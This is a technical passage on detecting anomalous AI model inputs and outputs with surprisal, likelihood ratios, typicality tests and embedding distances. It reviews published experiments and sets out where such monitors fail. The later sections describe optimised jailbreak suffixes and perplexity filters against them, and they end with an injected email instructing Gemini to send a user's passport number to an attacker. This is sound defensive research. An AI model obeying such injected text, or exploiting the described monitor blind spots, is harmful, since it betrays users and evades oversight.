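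Summing surprisal over a window of tokens causes fewer chance false alarms than checking each token alone. Even with exponential tails, five independent tokens would exceed their total expected surprisal by 30 nats only about 4 times in a billion. But surprising tokens tend to cluster in real text. An order number or an unfamiliar surname can fill a whole window, so the operator should set the threshold from ordinary transcripts rather than from a formula.

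Hyndman and Frazier (2026), in *Anomaly detection using surprisals*, convert each score into the share of observed scores that are at least as high. The scoring model can be wrong about the probabilities as long as it ranks the most surprising cases in roughly the right order. They suggest having enough data for at least ten ordinary scores to fall beyond the threshold, which means 1,000 transcripts for a 1% false-positive rate and 10,000 for 0.1%. For rarer events, they fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a flexible model of a distribution's tail, to the largest scores and extrapolate. Their main theory assumes independent observations, so it suits scores of separate transcripts better than scores of neighbouring tokens in one text.

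### Why topics hide a drift

So far, every reply in the example has had the same expected log-loss. Suppose instead that replies cover many topics and that mean entropy varies between topics with a standard deviation of 0.2 nats per token. For 1,000-token replies, this is a standard deviation of 200 nats. Including the 38 nats of ordinary variation brings the standard deviation of the total log-loss to √(200² + 38²), or about 204 nats.

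The 200-nat drift is then 0.98 standard deviations of the total, down from 5.3. With a 1% false-positive rate and normally distributed totals, the monitor would catch about 9% of drifting replies. Longer replies would not help, because the drift and the spread between topics both grow in proportion to length.

Subtracting each reply's entropy from its surprisal removes the spread between topics. The standard deviation returns to 38 nats, and the monitor would catch more than 99% of drifting replies. This assumes that the drift raises surprisal without raising the model's entropy. If both rose by 0.2 nats per token, the difference between them would not change.

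An experiment on office monitoring suggests that subtraction cannot fix every problem with a mean. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, fine-tuned a language model on simulated logs of office workers and scored each worker's day by its mean surprisal. The AUROC for finding days of misuse was 0.663. It rose to 0.843 when the score counted only the tokens that described behaviour and left out the calendar and the worker's profile. Most of this gain seems to have come from dropping tokens that had little to do with misuse, rather than from removing differences between workers, because comparing each insider's days of misuse only with that insider's normal days raised the AUROC of the original score only to 0.684.

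### What excess surprisal measures

Excess surprisal averages zero when the scoring model $p$ also wrote the text. Suppose instead that the tokens come from another distribution $q$, which could describe a different model or a person. At one position, with the preceding text fixed, the average surprisal under $p$ is

$$-\sum_v q(v)\log p(v) = -\sum_v q(v)\log q(v) + \sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)} = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

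The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra surprisal that results from predicting text from $q$ with the probabilities of $p$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) uses the same decomposition for whole sequences. Subtracting the entropy of $p$ and adding up the positions gives the expected excess surprisal:

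$$\mathrm{E}_q[M_n] = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathrm{E}_q\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,p_t) + H(q_t) - H(p_t)\big]$$

Here $q_t$ and $p_t$ are the two next-token distributions at position $t$, and the average is over texts drawn from $q$. An operator would like to measure the divergence, but the difference in entropy is added to it and can cancel or outweigh it.

| Next-token distribution of $p$ | How $q$ chooses | Divergence | $H(q)$ | $H(p)$ | Expected excess |
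|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | Same as $p$ | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | Even odds | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | Always the likelier token | 0.11 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.22 |
| Ten tokens at 0.1 each | Always the same token | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 | 0 |

Excess surprisal fails completely when the scoring model spreads its probability evenly over a set of tokens and the system always picks from that set. For example, a faulty system might write "Tuesday" every time "Tuesday" is one of ten equally likely tokens. Each "Tuesday" has a surprisal of 2.30 nats and the entropy is also 2.30 nats, so the excess is zero even after a thousand repetitions. Any other way of choosing among the ten tokens gives the same result. An excess near zero therefore doesn't prove that the text came from $p$.

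Raw surprisal has a different weakness on long replies. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared the entropy of models' own writing with the models' log-loss on human text. They tested base models, which have not been trained as assistants, with up to about 70 billion parameters. The entropy per token rose as the models' texts got longer, while the log-loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly. A threshold on mean surprisal set from human text would therefore flag more of a base model's output as it got longer. Larger models were hardly better on prose. Training as an assistant lowered the entropy, and in the largest models it became too low, so such a threshold can flag too much or too little. For text sampled from $p$, excess surprisal avoids this problem.

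### Oddballness

Another way to judge a token is to ask how much likelier its alternatives were, which is the idea behind oddballness. For a token with probability $p_i$, Gralinski and colleagues define

$$\xi(p_i) = \sum_j \max(0,\; p_j - p_i).$$

A token's score is the sum of the amounts by which the probability of each more likely token exceeds its own. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, the first scores 0, the second scores 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45, and the third scores (0.70 − 0.05) + (0.25 − 0.05) = 0.85. "Tuesday" scores 0 if it is one of ten equally likely tokens, while "wishes" scores 0.8 if its probability is 0.1 and that of "regards" is 0.9.

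In their tests on grammatical errors, the researchers measured detection with F0.5, a 100-point score that penalises false alarms more than misses. With the Mistral 7B model, oddballness scored 46.6 on Czech and 29.8 on Italian, compared with 41.9 and 26.0 for a threshold on probability. Oddballness scored higher in every language they tested. The best oddballness threshold for this model stayed between 0.79 and 0.95 across the datasets, while the best probability threshold varied by a factor of 50. A threshold that works on different kinds of text would make monitoring easier. Supervised detectors did much better than oddballness. On one English dataset, the best of them scored 72.9, compared with 43.2 for the best oddballness result.

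Oddballness never exceeds 1, so one very unlikely token cannot dominate a sum, but tokens with probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion can both score close to 1. Its expected value is also not zero for text from $p$. At a position with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it averages 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. A monitor would have to subtract this average at each position before adding up scores over a transcript. Oddballness also misses the repeated "Tuesday", because each token scores 0.

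### Testing against a named alternative

A monitor that scores tokens one at a time against $p$ cannot notice that the same equally likely token keeps coming up. A likelihood ratio can, if the operator names an alternative distribution $q$ that expects this pattern. The logarithm of the ratio is again a sum over tokens:

$$\log\frac{q(x_1,\dots,x_n)}{p(x_1,\dots,x_n)} = \sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\frac{q(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}$$

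For an operator who knows both distributions exactly, the best statistic is the ratio $q/p$. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false-positive rate has a higher detection rate than flagging the texts with the highest ratio. Flagging a text adds its probability under $p$ to the false-positive rate and its probability under $q$ to the detection rate, so starting with the highest ratios gives the largest increase in detection for each increase in false positives.

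| Text | Probability under $p$ | Probability under $q$ | Ratio $q/p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The common text | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| The less common text | 0.05 | 0.50 | 10 |
| Each of five rare texts | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

An operator could flag the five texts with the lowest probability under $p$, which would detect 5% of the output of $q$ at a false-positive rate of 5%. Flagging the less common text instead would detect 50% at the same false-positive rate.

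If $q$ gives every string of a given length the same probability, the likelihood ratio $q/p$ is highest where $p$ is lowest, so a threshold on total surprisal is a likelihood-ratio test. It is therefore the best possible test for detecting tokens picked uniformly at random from the vocabulary, but that guarantee doesn't extend to more fluent text.

The lemma does not help an operator who names the wrong alternative. If the text really comes from a third distribution $r$, the expected gain in the log-ratio at each position is

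$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p) - \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,q).$$

The ratio grows on average only if the alternative $q$ predicts the text better than the scoring model $p$ does, and it shrinks otherwise. So $q$ can be an imperfect model of the problematic text, as long as it is closer than $p$. How well ratios work on unfamiliar inputs has to be tested by experiment, which the next section covers.

### One in a million at any length

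A monitor that reads a reply as it appears checks its statistic after every token, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. For the likelihood ratio, Ville's inequality limits the chance over all the checks together. If the text comes from $p$ and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, then

$$P\left(\frac{q(x_1,\dots,x_n)}{p(x_1,\dots,x_n)} \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\ \text{for some } n\right) \le \alpha.$$

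Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain the result as a betting game. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and stakes all of it on every token. The payoff multiplies the stake by the token's probability under $q$ divided by its probability under $p$. If $p$ is the true distribution, the average multiplier is

$$\sum_v p(v)\,\frac{q(v)}{p(v)} = \sum_v q(v) = 1,$$

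so the game is fair. (If $p$ rules out some tokens that $q$ allows, the average is below 1 and the gambler does worse.) Now let the gambler stop on reaching $1/\alpha$ units. The expected final wealth is still at most 1. If the chance of reaching $1/\alpha$ were greater than $\alpha$, the expected wealth would be greater than $\alpha \times 1/\alpha = 1$, which is impossible. With $\alpha$ at one half, as *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) puts it, the odds of ever doubling one's money in a sequence of fair bets are no better than even.

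For a false-positive rate of one in a million, the log-ratio has to reach $\ln(1{,}000{,}000)$, or 13.8 nats. This threshold is the same for a reply of 100 tokens or 100,000 and requires no assumption about tails. At ten million replies a day, it would produce at most ten false alarms a day on average. For the repeated "Tuesday", an alternative that always predicts "Tuesday" gains 2.30 nats per token and reaches the threshold after six tokens.

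The guarantee requires the operator to fix $q$ in advance. Someone who read an ordinary reply first could choose a $q$ that gives that reply a probability of 1. The log-ratio would then equal the reply's whole log-loss, 500 nats in the running example, and every reply would look like overwhelming evidence. But $q$'s predictions may depend on earlier tokens, so $q$ can adapt to the text as it goes. The operator can also average several alternatives with weights chosen beforehand. The log-ratio for an equal average of ten candidates is at most $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, below that of the best candidate.

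For ordinary discrete tokens, the bound is somewhat conservative. The ratio usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it, and *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) points out that this makes the true false-positive rate lower than $\alpha$. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a lower threshold is enough if the maximum length is fixed in advance, so a provider that caps the length of its replies could use one.

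Changes late in a text are harder to detect. The log-ratio tends to fall while the text still comes from $p$, so after a switch to $q$ it must recover from that fall before it can reach the threshold. A CUSUM of log-ratios with no slack solves this by resetting to zero whenever the sum would become negative, which is equivalent to starting a new test at every token. Each test can raise a false alarm, so a simple bound multiplies $\alpha$ by the number of tokens. For 10,000 tokens, the operator can restore the one-in-a-million guarantee by adding $\ln(10{,}000)$, or 9.2 nats, to the threshold, which raises it to 23.0.

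### Replies have a known source, but user messages don't

Ville's inequality suits a model's replies because the operator knows their true distribution. As with excess surprisal, $p$ must be the distribution that the serving software samples from, after any change of temperature or removal of unlikely tokens. The guarantee holds for any prompt because it is conditional on the prompt. If the log ratio exceeds 13.8 nats, the operator has good reason to doubt that the reply came from $p$. However, the inequality limits only false alarms, and with a poorly chosen $q$ the test could miss every real problem.

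No such distribution exists for user messages. People do not sample them from $p$, so the bets are no longer fair and the ratio can grow on ordinary text. If $q$ is a newer model than $p$, for example, harmless questions about recent events could push the log ratio far past 13.8 nats because $q$ was trained on text about those events.

For inputs, the operator has to set the threshold from past traffic. Setting it for a false-positive rate of one in a million would require about ten million ordinary messages, by Hyndman and Frazier's rule of thumb, or else extrapolation from a fitted tail. The threshold would give that rate only as long as future messages resembled past ones.

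### When a shorter description exists

The requirement to fix $q$ in advance seems to conflict with common sense. If a supposedly fair coin landed heads 1,000 times in a row, people would suspect a trick even if nobody had named that alternative beforehand. The probability of the sequence can't be the reason, since every sequence of 1,000 fair tosses has probability $2^{-1000}$. Vitányi and Li (2008) observe in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* that a code based on probability alone gives a string of zeros the same code length as an irregular string.

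Their answer uses Kolmogorov complexity, written $K(x)$, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints the string $x$. A short program can print 1,000 heads, while for nearly all sequences no program is much shorter than the sequence itself. The randomness deficiency is the difference between the length that $p$ implies and the shortest possible length:

$$-\log_2 p(x) - K(x)$$

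The 1,000 heads have a deficiency of well over 900 bits. A sequence with heads at every odd position and irregular results elsewhere has a deficiency of about 500 bits, because a program that prints it has to store only the results at even positions.

Large deficiencies are rare because there are fewer than $2^{n-m}$ programs shorter than $n - m$ bits, so a fraction of less than $2^{-m}$ of $n$-bit strings can have one. A deficiency of more than 20 bits therefore occurs in fewer than one in a million sequences of fair coin tosses. *Problems of robustness for universal coding schemes* (2008) gives a version of this bound that covers every prefix of a sequence at once, as Ville's inequality does.

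Vitányi and Li show that the deficiency is, up to a constant, the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. The $q$ in this ratio is a universal distribution. For any computable distribution, it gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that distribution gives it. This $q$ is the same for all texts, so the operator has in effect fixed it in advance. Choosing $q$ after reading the reply fails here too, because a program that prints an arbitrary reply has to contain the reply and so saves no length.

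A string is therefore suspicious, meaning that it probably did not come from $p$, only if it has another description much shorter than the one $p$ implies. No program can compute $K(x)$ in general, but any specific short description gives a lower bound on the deficiency, up to a constant. A second language model or an ordinary file compressor can supply such a description. For the thousand repetitions of "Tuesday", the scoring model $p$ implies a length of about 2,303 nats, or 415 bytes, while a compressor would need fewer than 100 bytes. For the ordinary 1,000-token reply, the scoring model implies about 90 bytes and a compressor would typically need well over 1,000, so the compressor gives no reason for suspicion.

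## Do unfamiliar inputs receive low likelihood?

An operator who sets an input threshold from past traffic hopes that unfamiliar messages will have higher surprisal than ordinary ones. Researchers call a message out-of-distribution if it comes from a source unlike the model's training or tuning data. Users can send such messages without hostile intent, for example by pasting a server log into a travel assistant or sending Catalan text to a system that translates Spanish.

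Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that a model can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to images like those it was trained on, contrary to what image researchers had hoped. They trained Glow, a neural network that computes an exact likelihood for any image, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then tested it on SVHN, a collection of house number images. The CIFAR-10 test photographs averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers averaged 2.39, where a dimension is one colour value of one pixel and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the log-likelihood of the house number images was about 3,300 bits higher on average.

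The whole distribution of scores had shifted, so a few odd images could not be the cause. The same thing happened when the training images showed clothing and the test images showed handwritten digits. It also happened with PixelCNN, which predicts an image one value at a time, using the same chain rule as a language model.

### Why simple data can look familiar

The average surprisal of data from another source is that source's own entropy plus its divergence from the model, as the previous section derived. Only the divergence measures unfamiliarity. If $h$ is the home data, $r$ is the foreign data and $p$ is the model, the foreign data have the lower average surprisal whenever

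$$H(r) + \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p) < H(h) + \mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,p).$$

Foreign data can satisfy this by being simple, even if they look nothing like the home data. Nalisnick and colleagues also trained Glow on the house numbers and on the digits, which allows a rough check (in bits per dimension):

| Foreign images | Under a model trained on them | Under the model trained on the home images | Home images under that same model |
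|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 2.06 | 2.39 | 3.46 (CIFAR-10) |
| Handwritten digits | 1.26 | 1.83 | 2.96 (clothing) |

The mismatch added about 0.33 bits to the house numbers, but without it they would have needed about 1.41 fewer bits than the photographs. For the digits, the mismatch added 0.57 bits to a baseline that was 1.70 bits lower than that of the training images. These figures are approximate because no model gives the exact entropy of its own data. The difference in baselines explains why the effect ran in only one direction. A model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood, because the photographs were both unfamiliar and harder to predict.

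The researchers analyzed a restricted version of Glow and traced the gap to the location and variance of the data and the curvature of the model's log-likelihood. Roughly, if the log-likelihood decreases away from a peak, images that vary little and stay near the peak receive higher likelihoods.

Unfamiliar inputs can receive high likelihood. Server logs, licence notices and numbered lists are repetitive, so a language model can predict them easily after a few lines, even if no user has sent one before.

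### Typical sets, wrong models and changed scales

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) attribute the paradox to the typical set. They illustrate this with a bell curve in 3,072 dimensions. The density is highest at the centre, yet nearly every sample lies about 55 standard deviations (√3,072) away from it. Similarly, the image model trained on clothing gave an all-black image the highest density of any input tested, but never generated one.

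They therefore proposed flagging a batch of $M$ inputs if its average log-loss is too far from the model's entropy in either direction:

$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - \hat H\right| > \epsilon$$

Here $\hat H$ is the average log-loss on the training images, and $\epsilon$ is set by repeatedly resampling held-out images from the same distribution. The test can flag inputs for being too probable, and it caught several of the image sets that a plain threshold had missed. But its success on the same pair of image sets varied drastically between kinds of model. It also misses data from outside the training distribution when the log-loss is close to $\hat H$.

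Another diagnosis is that the models are wrong. If house numbers never occur in the training distribution, a perfect model of that distribution would give them a likelihood of zero, and nobody would need a typicality test. The typicality experiments provide weak evidence of such errors. Nalisnick and colleagues first estimated the entropy from model-generated images, but detection was markedly better when they used the training images instead. For a perfect model, the two estimates would agree. The two diagnoses are compatible, since errors in a model could cause the high densities and a typicality test could still use that model.

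A more basic objection applies to any continuous data. A density is probability per unit of some scale, so it changes when the scale does. Suppose a model spreads brightness $x$ evenly between 0 and 1, which gives every value a density of 1. If an engineer stores $y = x^2$ instead, the density becomes 5 at $x = 0.1$ and 0.56 at $x = 0.9$. The images and the probability of any set of them stay the same, but the density at $x = 0.1$ is now nine times the density at $x = 0.9$. A ranking by density therefore depends partly on how the data is encoded.

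This objection does not apply to the log-probability of a token sequence. Tokens are discrete, so each sequence has a probability rather than a density, and renumbering the vocabulary leaves it unchanged. A weaker version applies to mean surprisal, because a different tokeniser would divide the same text into a different number of tokens. The full objection applies if a monitor converts text into continuous vectors and estimates their density. A ratio of two densities avoids it, since a change of scale multiplies both by the same factor.

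### Subtracting a background model

A likelihood ratio also removes the advantage of simple data. If $b$ is a broad background model, the mean surprisal of foreign data under $p$ minus its mean surprisal under $b$ is

$$\big[H(r) + \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p)\big] - \big[H(r) + \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,b)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p) - \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,b),$$

and the entropy cancels. Here are some invented figures for the travel assistant, in nats per token, where $p$ is a model fitted to ordinary requests:

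| Message | Entropy | Surprisal under $p$ | Surprisal under $b$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 2.5 | 2.6 | 3.0 | −0.4 |
| Pasted server log | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 | +0.5 |
| Long personal story | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 | +0.4 |

A threshold on surprisal could flag the story but would miss the server log, which has the lowest surprisal of the three messages. A threshold on the difference would flag both, but only if $b$ predicts the foreign text better than $p$ does.

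Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, tested likelihood ratios on requests to dialogue systems. They adapted a method that Jie Ren and colleagues had used on DNA sequences, in which the background model learns from corrupted copies of the in-domain training data. The corruption is meant to destroy meaning but keep surface statistics, so that these cancel out in the ratio. Gangal's team replaced each word with probability 0.5, drawing the replacement from the vocabulary uniformly, in proportion to word frequency, or in proportion to the square root of word frequency.

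The experiments used two collections of requests, which average about seven words each. For ROSTD, people wrote 4,590 sensible sentences that fitted none of an assistant's existing categories, such as setting an alarm or checking the weather. One of these sentences is a question about how much the user spent yesterday. SNIPS has no unfamiliar sentences, so some categories of request were withheld from training and treated as unfamiliar. The false-positive rates below are at a 95% detection rate.

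| Score | ROSTD: AUROC | ROSTD: false positives | SNIPS: AUROC | SNIPS: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | 0.954 | 19% | 0.817 | 55% |
| Ratio, even replacement | 0.947 | 37% | 0.900 | 45% |
| Ratio, by frequency | 0.936 | 42% | 0.940 | 27% |
| Ratio, by square root | 0.964 | 20% | 0.927 | 35% |

Gangal and colleagues write that the ratio always outperforms likelihood alone, but their results are mixed. On ROSTD, two of the three ratios had a lower AUROC than likelihood alone, and all three had a higher false-positive rate.

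Category labels helped more consistently. The researchers trained a model to estimate the likelihood of a sentence within each category of request, then averaged these likelihoods, weighting each category by how common it was. This raised the AUROC to 0.974 on ROSTD and 0.852 on SNIPS. Adding the square-root ratio raised these scores to 0.982 and 0.942.

### New style and new meaning

The ratio may have helped more on SNIPS because the withheld requests probably differed from the familiar ones mainly in what they asked for, which researchers call a semantic shift. Both sets came from the same collection, so they probably shared a style. In ROSTD, different people wrote the foreign sentences, so the wording may have changed as well, which would be a background shift.

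Likelihood alone should be better at detecting a change of style than a change of meaning. A change of style can affect nearly every token, and its effect on the log-loss adds up like the drift in the previous section, while a change of meaning may affect only two or three words in an otherwise ordinary sentence. Likelihood's AUROC of 0.954 on ROSTD and 0.817 on SNIPS fits this explanation.

The evidence is limited, however. The SNIPS test set has only 700 sentences, and the AUROC for likelihood had a standard deviation of 0.06 across five random choices of withheld categories. The models were also single-layer LSTMs, an older and much smaller kind of network than today's language models.

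An operator who fine-tunes a large model already has a more capable background model, the original base model. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) object in *Trust the Typical* that detectors built on this ratio need too much compute and assume that the base model covers every anomaly. The extra compute is one more scoring pass per message, which some operators could accept. The coverage assumption is a more serious problem, because a message that neither model predicts well could have a ratio near 1.

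The case for a likelihood ratio may be stronger for large models than for the LSTMs. A base model trained on much of the web has already learned to predict server logs, contracts and Catalan. These kinds of text therefore diverge little from its predictions, and its surprisal mostly reflects how predictable each kind is. Detecting that such messages are unusual for the operator's service requires a comparison with the operator's own traffic.

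### Summaries and translations

Ren and colleagues tested perplexity on PEGASUS-large, a summariser fine-tuned on BBC articles, and scored its summaries rather than the articles. They tested it on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, Reddit stories, news from 38 major publications and two sets of casual dialogues. They also trained a small English–French translator and tested it on nine other datasets. Unlike most current chatbots, both models encode the whole input before writing anything. They are also far smaller than those chatbots.

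Perplexity detected the dialogues with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.85, but its AUROC was only 0.67 on the news from the 38 publications. It did worst on the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, where its AUROC was below 0.5, and averaging it over ten randomly perturbed runs of the model raised that to just 0.50. One failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted", a stock sentence that can be highly probable even though it is useless as a summary.

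Their alternative score uses embeddings, the vectors of numbers that a model computes to represent a text. They averaged the vectors over the input or the output to get one vector $z$ per text. They then fitted one bell curve to 10,000 home examples, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and another to general web text, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$. The score, called relative Mahalanobis distance, is the difference between two squared distances:

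$$(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu) - (z-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0)$$

The log-density of a Gaussian is a constant minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance from its mean. So, apart from constants, the score is a log-likelihood ratio between general and in-domain text, computed on embeddings instead of tokens. When applied to the output, it detected the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles with an AUROC of 0.96.

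In translation, perplexity often pointed the wrong way. The last column gives BLEURT, an automatic quality score, which averaged 0.67 on held-out home text.

| Foreign text | AUROC of perplexity | AUROC of relative distance (input) | Translation quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtitles | 0.36 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Information technology | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| Medical | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Koran | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
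| Law | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.78 |

The model translated subtitles and technical text worse than text from its training domain, yet its translations of them tended to have lower perplexity. Simplicity may explain part of this, since subtitles contain many short stock phrases. Neither score flagged the legal text, but this would have done little harm because the model translated that text better than any other. The legal text also shared more of its distinct words with the training data than any other set did.

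A model can handle some unfamiliar inputs well. *RAINPROOF* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) found that detectors can reject inputs that a system processes well and keep others that it processes badly. The paper's detector uses only the system's next-token distributions. Its simplest version averages how far these distributions are from uniform. If the distance is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, it equals the logarithm of the vocabulary size minus the next-token entropy at each position. They flag inputs with high scores, so the detector responds to unusual confidence, the opposite of an ordinary perplexity alarm. They set the threshold so that it would wrongly flag at most 20% of in-distribution inputs.

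### Judging quality on unfamiliar inputs

An operator might settle for using perplexity to pick out bad outputs, whatever their source. Ren and colleagues tested this by having people rate 100 summaries from each of four datasets. They measured how well perplexity agreed with the ratings using Kendall's τ, the share of summary pairs that the two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

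On BBC articles, τ between low perplexity and high ratings was 0.256, meaning that the two measures put roughly 63% of pairs in the same order. It fell to 0.186 for CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, 0.081 for Reddit stories and 0.068 for chat dialogues, where they matched on about 53% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. With 100 summaries, chance typically produces values of about 0.07 in either direction, so perplexity may have carried no information about quality on the two least familiar datasets. In translation, τ fell less, from 0.31 on in-domain text to about 0.22 on the Koran and on medical, technical and subtitle text.

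Unlike perplexity, the relative distance on outputs tracked quality better across datasets than within one. Its τ with quality was only 0.053 among BBC summaries alone. With all four datasets mixed, it reached 0.385, compared with 0.300 for perplexity, because the less familiar datasets also got worse summaries. Adding the two scores' percentile ranks gave 0.415. For the mixed translations, combining perplexity with the input distance raised τ from 0.286 to 0.361. So an operator may do better to use embeddings to judge how familiar an input is and perplexity to rank the outputs for familiar inputs.

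### Typicality without token probabilities

Ganguly and colleagues also looked for typicality in embeddings rather than likelihoods. Their detector, T3, uses three small pretrained networks to convert a prompt into vectors. It learns from about 40,000 ordinary prompts, with no harmful examples.

T3 computes four features for each new prompt from distances between vectors. A prompt's neighbourhood is the smallest region around it that contains its nearest neighbours. The first two features are whether the new prompt falls within any ordinary prompt's neighbourhood, and how many such neighbourhoods contain it. The other two are whether the new prompt's own neighbourhood contains any ordinary prompts, and what share of them it contains. A statistical model fitted to the features of ordinary prompts then flags unusual combinations. The new prompt's neighbourhood depends on the other new prompts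 in the batch, so the same prompt could get a different score in a different batch.

On six collections of toxic or hateful text, the better version of T3 had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.99. On one of them, OffensEval, it flagged only 2% of safe prompts when set to detect 95% of the harmful texts. But the safe test prompts came from the same instruction datasets as the training prompts, while the harmful texts came from elsewhere, including social media. A detector could therefore score well by distinguishing social media posts from instructions.

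The researchers also tested a dataset in which the safe and harmful examples are alternative replies to the same prompts. Every method, including T3, had an AUROC of about 0.5. They attribute this to profanity in the supposedly safe replies and to how similar the paired replies are. This is reasonable, but the result would be the same if T3 mostly detected a text's source. The experiments are therefore better evidence that embeddings can be used to detect unfamiliar text than that unfamiliar text is harmful.

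False alarms on unusual but harmless messages remain a problem. OR-Bench tests for them with safe prompts that a filter might mistake for dangerous ones. At a 95% detection rate, the two versions of T3 had false-positive rates of 22% and 25%, compared with 15% for Llama Guard 3 1B, a small classifier trained on labelled examples.

The multilingual results are open to a similar doubt. After training on English prompts only, the better version of T3 detected toxic prompts in 14 languages with AUROCs of about 0.98. But the safe prompts in the comparison came from the detector's own English corpus, so T3 might have reached these scores partly by detecting that a prompt was not in English. In that case, it would also flag a harmless question in German.

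## Does the likelihood of a prompt reveal an attack?

A jailbreak is a prompt that tries to make a model do something its developer trained it to refuse. In 2023, researchers showed that a computer search could find strings of tokens that, when added to the end of a forbidden request, made several chatbots comply. These suffixes looked like a jumble of words, fragments and punctuation, so perplexity was an obvious way to detect them.

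### Why machine-made suffixes looked improbable

The search chose tokens only for their effect on the model's reply. Few tokens continue a sentence sensibly at any given position, so most of the chosen ones were very improbable.

A suffix of tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 gives a rough idea of how much an attack can raise a prompt's surprisal. Its entropy is ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats per token, and its expected surprisal can't be lower than that under any scoring model. If a 20-token request averages 3 nats per token and a 20-token suffix averages 10.8, the whole prompt averages 6.9 nats, a perplexity of about 1,000, compared with 20 for the request alone. Optimised suffixes are not quite random, but they are close to the uniform case, which is the only one where a threshold on surprisal is the best possible test.

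The same suffix would raise the whole prompt's perplexity only from 20 to 41 if it followed a 200-token request, but a 20-token window over the suffix would have a perplexity of 50,000.

*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) tested whether a prompt's perplexity reveals an attack. It found that nearly 90% of the optimised attack strings had a perplexity above 1,000, according to *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026). A perplexity threshold alone also flagged ordinary prompts, so Alon and Kamfonas added a small trained classifier that used both perplexity and prompt length in tokens.

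It makes sense that length would help. A three-token message reaches a perplexity of 1,000 with a total surprisal of 21 nats, which a single rare surname could nearly supply, whereas a 40-token message needs 276 nats. But the classifier has to learn from examples of attacks, and one of the main attractions of a likelihood score is that it doesn't need them. Alon and Kamfonas also acknowledged that their method fails on human-written jailbreaks.

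Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested two filters on five chat models with 6 or 7 billion parameters. One used the perplexity of the whole prompt, and the other used the highest perplexity of any ten-token chunk. They set each threshold at the highest value among a set of harmful requests without adversarial suffixes. All of those requests therefore passed, so the filters could detect only the suffixes.

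Almost none of the prompts with optimised suffixes passed. The only exceptions were 1% of the prompts scored by ChatGLM with the whole-prompt filter. The filters also flagged many ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a collection for testing chatbots:

| Scoring model | Flagged by whole-prompt filter | Flagged by windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon | 2.7% | 3.9% |
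| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

Jain and colleagues conclude that rejecting about one in ten harmless requests would be untenable, but that the filter could be useful if it passed flagged prompts to other defences. The false-positive rates depend partly on how they set the thresholds. An operator who set them using ordinary traffic instead could choose a lower rate and might miss few extra attacks, because the attack suffixes were so improbable, though the experiment did not test this.

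### Injections hidden in emails

Hostile prompts can also be fluent, and then their perplexity may be no higher than that of ordinary text. Google DeepMind compared unreadable and readable attacks in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). An indirect prompt injection is a set of hostile instructions inside material that a model retrieves, such as an email or a web page. In this test, a user asked Gemini to summarise an email, and instructions in the email told Gemini to send the user's passport number to an attacker.

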